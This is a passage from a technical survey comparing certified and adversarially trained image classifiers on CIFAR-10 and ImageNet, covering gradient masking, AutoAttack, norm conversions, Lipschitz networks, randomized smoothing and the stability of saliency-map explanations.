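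The sampled guarantee is more useful for comparing explanations when many features are revealed. With 100 additional patches, smoothing would need λ of at most 0.005 to give any guarantee, which would hide almost the whole image, while sampling still gave informative rates. On image classifiers, LIME and a similar method, SHAP, had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all the methods did better than random selection. The differences were less clear on text.

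Mild smoothing, which kept each feature visible with a probability of at least one half, still generally raised stability rates with little loss of accuracy. In a simplified setting, Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the distance between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ. For example, when λ = 1/2, a lower bound of 0.6 rises to 0.8.

### When a faithful explanation has to change

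The certificates for saliency maps assume that a good explanation stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. This assumption is reasonable only if the model's own behaviour also stays nearly the same.

Near a decision boundary, a small input change may require the explanation to change. Suppose a classifier gives class A the score x₁ and class B the score x₂, and explains its answer by the gradient of the winning score. The explanation is (1, 0) when A wins and (0, 1) when B wins. At (3.01, 3), a tiny change can switch both the label and the explanation, and an explanation that stayed at (1, 0) would then be wrong. More generally, if explanations of different labels always differ, the explanation's robust radius can't be larger than the label's. An explanation that gives both classes' weights wouldn't have to change, because it describes how the scores depend on the features,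 not why one class won.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, evaluate explanation methods by training several models on different parts of a dataset and comparing the models' explanations of the same image. Two models' explanations should be similar if both models classify the image correctly, and different if only one does. A method that always produced the same map would meet the first requirement but fail the second. They found that 1-Lipschitz networks did better than ordinary ones on both measures. Their tests compare retrained models on the same image, so they don't show how an explanation should behave when the input changes.

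A faithful explanation may have to change even where small input changes cannot alter the label. The earlier model with the score max(x₁, x₂) − 1 uses only the larger feature, so its gradient at (3.01, 3) is (1, 0). Averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.25 gives about (0.51, 0.49). The average is far more stable, but it wrongly suggests that the model relies on both features almost equally at that input.

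The averaged gradient accurately describes the averaged score, so using that score for the prediction as well would make the explanation both faithful and stable. An input change of length 0.01 could then move the gradient by at most 0.032, whereas in the original model it can switch the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The prediction would also change, because the averaged score differs slightly from the original one and can give a different label near the decision boundary.

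## Certified models against adversarially trained ones

Many of the strongest defences against adversarial examples have no certificate. They rely on adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Researchers test the trained network by attacking it, so its score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whereas a certified score is a lower bound.

When the norm and radius are comparable, adversarially trained networks score well above certified ones. Published scores can suggest the opposite because they cover changes of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, one of the best certified networks has a certified accuracy of 81.7%, while the best-known adversarially trained network has an accuracy under attack of 73.7%, but the attack allows changes 12 times larger than the certificate covers if every pixel changes equally. Part of the adversarially trained networks' lead comes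 from loose proofs, and part comes from the compromises that make a proof possible for certified networks.

### Training on attacked images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

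Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner step looks for the allowed change to the image that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that changed image.

The inner step has an exact solution for a linear classifier, but training a deep network requires a search. With ε = 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random allowed change and take ten steps of projected gradient descent, each moving every pixel value by 2/255. They estimate that a training update with this search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

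The attack can miss the worst change, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. If the attack finds a loss of 0.3 and the true maximum is 2.0, the image adds only 0.3 to the training loss. Bound-propagation training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed, for instance, by passing intervals through the network. A low upper bound proves that the worst-case loss is low, which a low loss found by an attack can only suggest.

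A weaker search takes less computation but is less reliable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Ten-step training gave 46.95% accuracy at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. FreeAT, which saves time by using the same gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights, gave 40.23% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255.

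One-step training can also collapse suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Training with a single large step covers only the point where the step lands, so a network can learn to classify both the original image and that point correctly while misclassifying an image halfway between them. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% at 8/255. The only method in the comparison that did better was a multi-step method that used several times as much compute.

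### Penalties on the gradient

Some defences replace the inner search of adversarial training with a penalty. For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is approximately L(x) + ∇L·δ, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. By the dual-norm formula, the largest value of this approximation over all changes of ℓ∞ size at most ε is L(x) + ε‖∇L‖₁. Adding ε‖∇L‖₁ to the training loss therefore approximates adversarial training without running an attack.

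The approximation fails if the gradient changes within the allowed set. A local-linearity penalty addresses this by measuring the largest error g of the linear approximation:

g = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L·δ|

If g were known exactly, these quantities would give a certificate. Suppose the loss is 0.10, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 5, ε is 8/255 and g is 0.20. The loss can then rise to at most 0.10 + 0.157 + 0.20 = 0.457. A cross-entropy loss below 0.693 means the correct class has a probability above one half, so the label can't change.

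In practice, training looks for g with another gradient search, which can miss the maximum, so these penalties are empirical defences and give no certificate. The stability penalty of self-explaining networks gives no certificate for the same reason.

### When the attack fails but the model is weak

A model can have a low gradient penalty if its loss is flat at the training image, even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away. A gradient-based attack that starts on the flat part gets no useful direction, so it may fail even though a harmful change exists, a problem called gradient masking.

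The linear classifier from the start of the report shows how easily a gradient-based attack can fail. At the input (3, 1) its score is 8, and its ℓ∞ radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. Multiplying the score by 1,000 leaves every label and the radius unchanged, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss then contains a factor of about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero. An attack that starts at the input and may change each feature by up to 1.2 therefore leaves the input unchanged, although lowering both features by 1.2 would change the label.

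A certificate isn't fooled by this rescaling, because the Lipschitz constant also grows by a factor of 1,000.

Gradient masking once made many weak defences look strong. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine uncertified defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to them broke six completely and one partially. Brau and colleagues describe the same pattern over the following years, in which new defences resisted known attacks until someone improved or merely retuned the attacks.

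One warning sign is an attack that succeeds more often without gradients than with them. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes this comparison, with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference, in an automatic check before the main robustness tests.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail, so a weakness in one attack doesn't decide the result. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled, so the trick in the linear example doesn't work against it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the closest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, using only the network's scores.

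*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that researchers widely consider AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation. The choice of attack matters because it affects measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the paper was 62% accurate under the single-step FGSM attack but only 49% in the hardest test.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers also invite attacks designed for a particular model, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

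### The trap in converting norms

A fair comparison needs the same test images, norm and radius and, as far as possible, the same training images. Published results often use different norms. Most networks with known Lipschitz constants are certified against ℓ2 changes, while the best-known adversarial training benchmark uses ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each value by an amount *a* produces a change with ℓ2 length *a*√3072, or about 55.4*a*. An ℓ2 certificate of radius *r* therefore guarantees robustness to all ℓ∞ changes up to *r*/55.4, and no larger ℓ∞ guarantee follows from it.

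| ℓ2 radius certified | ℓ∞ radius guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 1.30/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| 443/255 | 8/255 |

The guarantee at the usual certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers less than one step on the 255-step colour scale. Covering the ℓ∞ benchmark would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one is just as wasteful, because an ℓ2 change can put its whole length on one colour value. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255. Neither threat model contains the other, because the ℓ2 set of radius 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36/255, while the ℓ∞ set of radius 8/255 allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255 at once.

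In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of BRONet, their 1-Lipschitz network, against ℓ∞ attacks. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 but fell to 21.0% at 8/255.

### Two parts of the gap under ℓ2

The difference between an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack and a certified network's certified accuracy has two parts. The first is the gap between the certified network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, which measures how loose the proof is. The second is the gap between the two networks' accuracies under attack, which measures how much accuracy is lost by constraining a network so that it can be certified.

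For each radius, the table gives the certified accuracy that Lai and colleagues report for a medium-sized BRONet, then its accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.1% | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| 36/255 | 69.9% / 76.1% | 40.0% / 47.3% | 29.2% / 36.3% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% / 69.7% | 28.7% / 41.0% | 19.7% / 31.7% |
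| 108/255 | 40.4% / 62.6% | 19.4% / 35.5% | 12.3% / 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap grows from 6.2 percentage points at the smallest radius to 22.2 at the largest. The certificate assumes that the margin falls at the maximum possible rate all the way to the boundary. If it falls at half that rate, an image with a certified radius of 0.2 is robust up to 0.4, so more robust images go uncertified as the test radius grows. Some of the gap may also come from harmful changes that AutoAttack didn't find.

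*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16, an adversarially robust network, has a clean accuracy of 95.51% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 87.28% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This radius is 127.5/255, slightly larger than BRONet's largest, 108/255. An ideal attack is at least as successful at a larger radius, so the comparison if anything favours BRONet, yet the robust network is still 24.7 points ahead under attack.

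The total gap at that radius is therefore at least 46.9 points. The looseness of the proof accounts for 22.2 points, slightly less than half, which a perfect verifier would eliminate. The other 24.7 points come from the difference between the networks.

The 24.7-point gap probably overstates how much the Lipschitz constraint hurts performance. A WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million parameters, compared with 37 million for the medium BRONet. Leading adversarially trained networks also generally train on millions of images produced by a generative model, whereas the BRONet scores in the table match those of the version trained without such images.

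The next table shows how much size and generated images matter on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt is the 1-Lipschitz design that Hu and colleagues scaled up by updating orthogonal matrices directly.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ2 36/255 | Certified, ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
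| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Generated images raise BRONet's certified accuracy at the larger radius by 12 points, more than any change of architecture in the table. The largest LipNeXt comes within three points of the robust WideResNet's accuracy on clean images, but at 108/255 its certified accuracy is at least 31 points below the WideResNet's accuracy under attack. Hu and colleagues report no attack results for LipNeXt, so it's unclear how much of this gap arises because LipNeXt is less robust and how much because its certificate understates its robustness.

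### A different split under ℓ∞

Under ℓ∞, the natural certified competitors to adversarially trained models are networks trained with bound propagation. IBP passes the full set of allowed changes through the network as intervals. SABR uses a smaller box around a harmful point found by an attack, and STAPS combines this with attacks inside the network. SABR and STAPS do not minimise a strict upper bound on the worst-case loss, so their certificates come from separate verification after training.

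| Network | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| BRONet | 2/255 | 81.6% | No ℓ∞ certificate | 68.8% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| BRONet | 8/255 | 81.6% | No ℓ∞ certificate | 21.0% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 | 8/255 | 93.68% | None | 73.71% |

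At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, BRONet resists attack slightly better than STAPS and SABR, the two networks trained for this norm. But its certified accuracy is 42.5%, about 20 points below theirs, when its ℓ2 radius of 108/255 is converted to an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255.

At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy is only 0.4 points below its accuracy under attack, so the proof is almost exact. The adversarially trained network is 38 points more accurate under attack, and better verification could therefore close almost none of this gap. Interval training favours networks whose bounds stay tight, and these networks seem too limited to classify well, since SABR's accuracy is only 52.0% even without an attack.

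Lai and colleagues collected the bound-propagation scores from papers published in 2023, and newer methods may have improved on them. The last row shows the best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. *Auto-ART* still treats an older score of 70.69% as the state of the art, but in 2026 Brau and colleagues gave Bartoldson's result that status.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* finds that no robust CIFAR-10 network in its ℓ∞ comparison is as accurate on clean images as an ordinary network of the same architecture. For directly matched networks, the difference is between 4.8 and 7.8 points.

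### ImageNet and smoothing

ImageNet is harder for Lipschitz networks. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and two million extra generated training images, reaches 52.3% and 40.7%. LipNeXt's larger size thus gives about the same certified accuracy as BRONet's extra images. At a radius of 1, a LipNeXt trained for that radius has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

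Randomized smoothing does much better on this dataset. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained image generator to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to a pretrained classifier. They certified 71% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is 30 points more than LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius less than a third as large. The comparison is uneven because their classifier learned from additional images and the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

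*VanillaBench* lists an adversarially robust ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 78.80% and an accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so even an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.66/255. These scores therefore can't be ranked against the certified ones.

### What each guarantee costs

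Adversarial training takes a lot of computation but adds none to prediction, because the trained network classifies an image in one pass, like any other network. The best CIFAR-10 network used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and trained on 300 million different generated images, although the dataset has only 50,000 original training photographs.

Lipschitz networks avoid the inner attack, but their constrained layers add computation. Lai and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 BRONet without generated images on a single workstation graphics card. On ImageNet, BRONet needs 10.5 minutes per pass through the training data on a machine with eight H100 processors, so the full 400 passes take about 70 hours. LipNeXt needs 8.9 minutes per pass with one billion parameters and 17.8 minutes with two billion. It is fast for its size because it trains in a 16-bit number format, whereas BRONet's Fourier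 transforms need a slower one. Both designs give a prediction and its certificate in a single pass through the network.

Certifying a network trained with interval bounds takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, because the program carries a lower and an upper value through each layer. Tighter proofs take longer, and a complete verifier may run out of time.

Smoothing can use an existing classifier, so it may need little or no training, but it takes by far the most computation to use of any method. According to Hu and colleagues, it needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image. Most studies therefore certify at most 1,000 test images. Published evaluations usually keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1% per image, and lowering it further requires more passes.

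### More data and the limit near 90%

Larger networks need more data to become more robust. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding generated images to its training data, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images reversed this decline.

Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Continuing to gain at that rate soon requires very large datasets, since ten doublings multiply the data by more than a thousand. The gain per doubling can also be smaller. BRONet's four million generated images amount to more than six doublings of the original data but added only 7.7 points at 36/255.

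Bartoldson and colleagues studied the same question for adversarial training by fitting formulas to the results of hundreds of training runs. The formulas helped them use computation more efficiently, and their network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous record was 70.69%, set by a network more than three times as large with the same amount of training computation. But the formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, no matter how much data and computation go into training. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

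Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network, to find out why the limit isn't 100%. The team judged 727 of them invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. Some had become ambiguous, and for 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%.

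This estimate is rough because it comes from only three human participants, all from the research team. If it is right, it also affects how to read certificates at 8/255. A certified network that keeps the label "horse" for every allowed change passes the test, even if some of those changes would make a person see a different animal.

### Readable gradients

Adversarial training also changes what a network's gradients look like. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that a person would consider relevant.

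One possible reason appears in a linear model. Suppose a pixel's value is on average 0.02 above the midpoint in one class and 0.02 below it in the other. Giving the pixel a weight of w adds 0.02w to the average margin. But if ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can use the same pixel to subtract 0.031w. Adversarial training therefore tends to remove weak features like this one and keep those whose class averages are more than ε from the midpoint.

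The misleading images in Bartoldson's study fit this explanation. The attack that produced them mostly followed the network's gradients, and the resulting changes sometimes looked to people like features of the wrong class.

Readable gradients can still be unstable. When Levine and colleagues attacked saliency maps on MNIST, the adversarially trained network's maps were barely more stable than the ordinary network's. Adversarial training on the label may therefore make an explanation clearer without making it much harder to manipulate.

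### Interpretable models and the rankings

The leading networks in these comparisons are WideResNets, transformers and large 1-Lipschitz networks, none of which is interpretable by design. RobustBench mainly ranks empirical defences, but it also accepts certified models and has included at least one in its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking. Its rules would exclude some interpretable models, such as decision trees. To prevent gradient masking, the rules require models to have gradients that are generally nonzero, and a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere because its output is constant within each leaf. The rules also require deterministic predictions, which excludes ordinary randomized smoothing.

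Prototype classifiers, self-explaining networks and concept bottleneck models could meet these requirements, but the available scores suggest they would rank low. On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein's shallow prototype classifier scores 31 points below LipNeXt trained without generated images in certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and their perceptual version fails completely under attack at the standard ℓ∞ radius.
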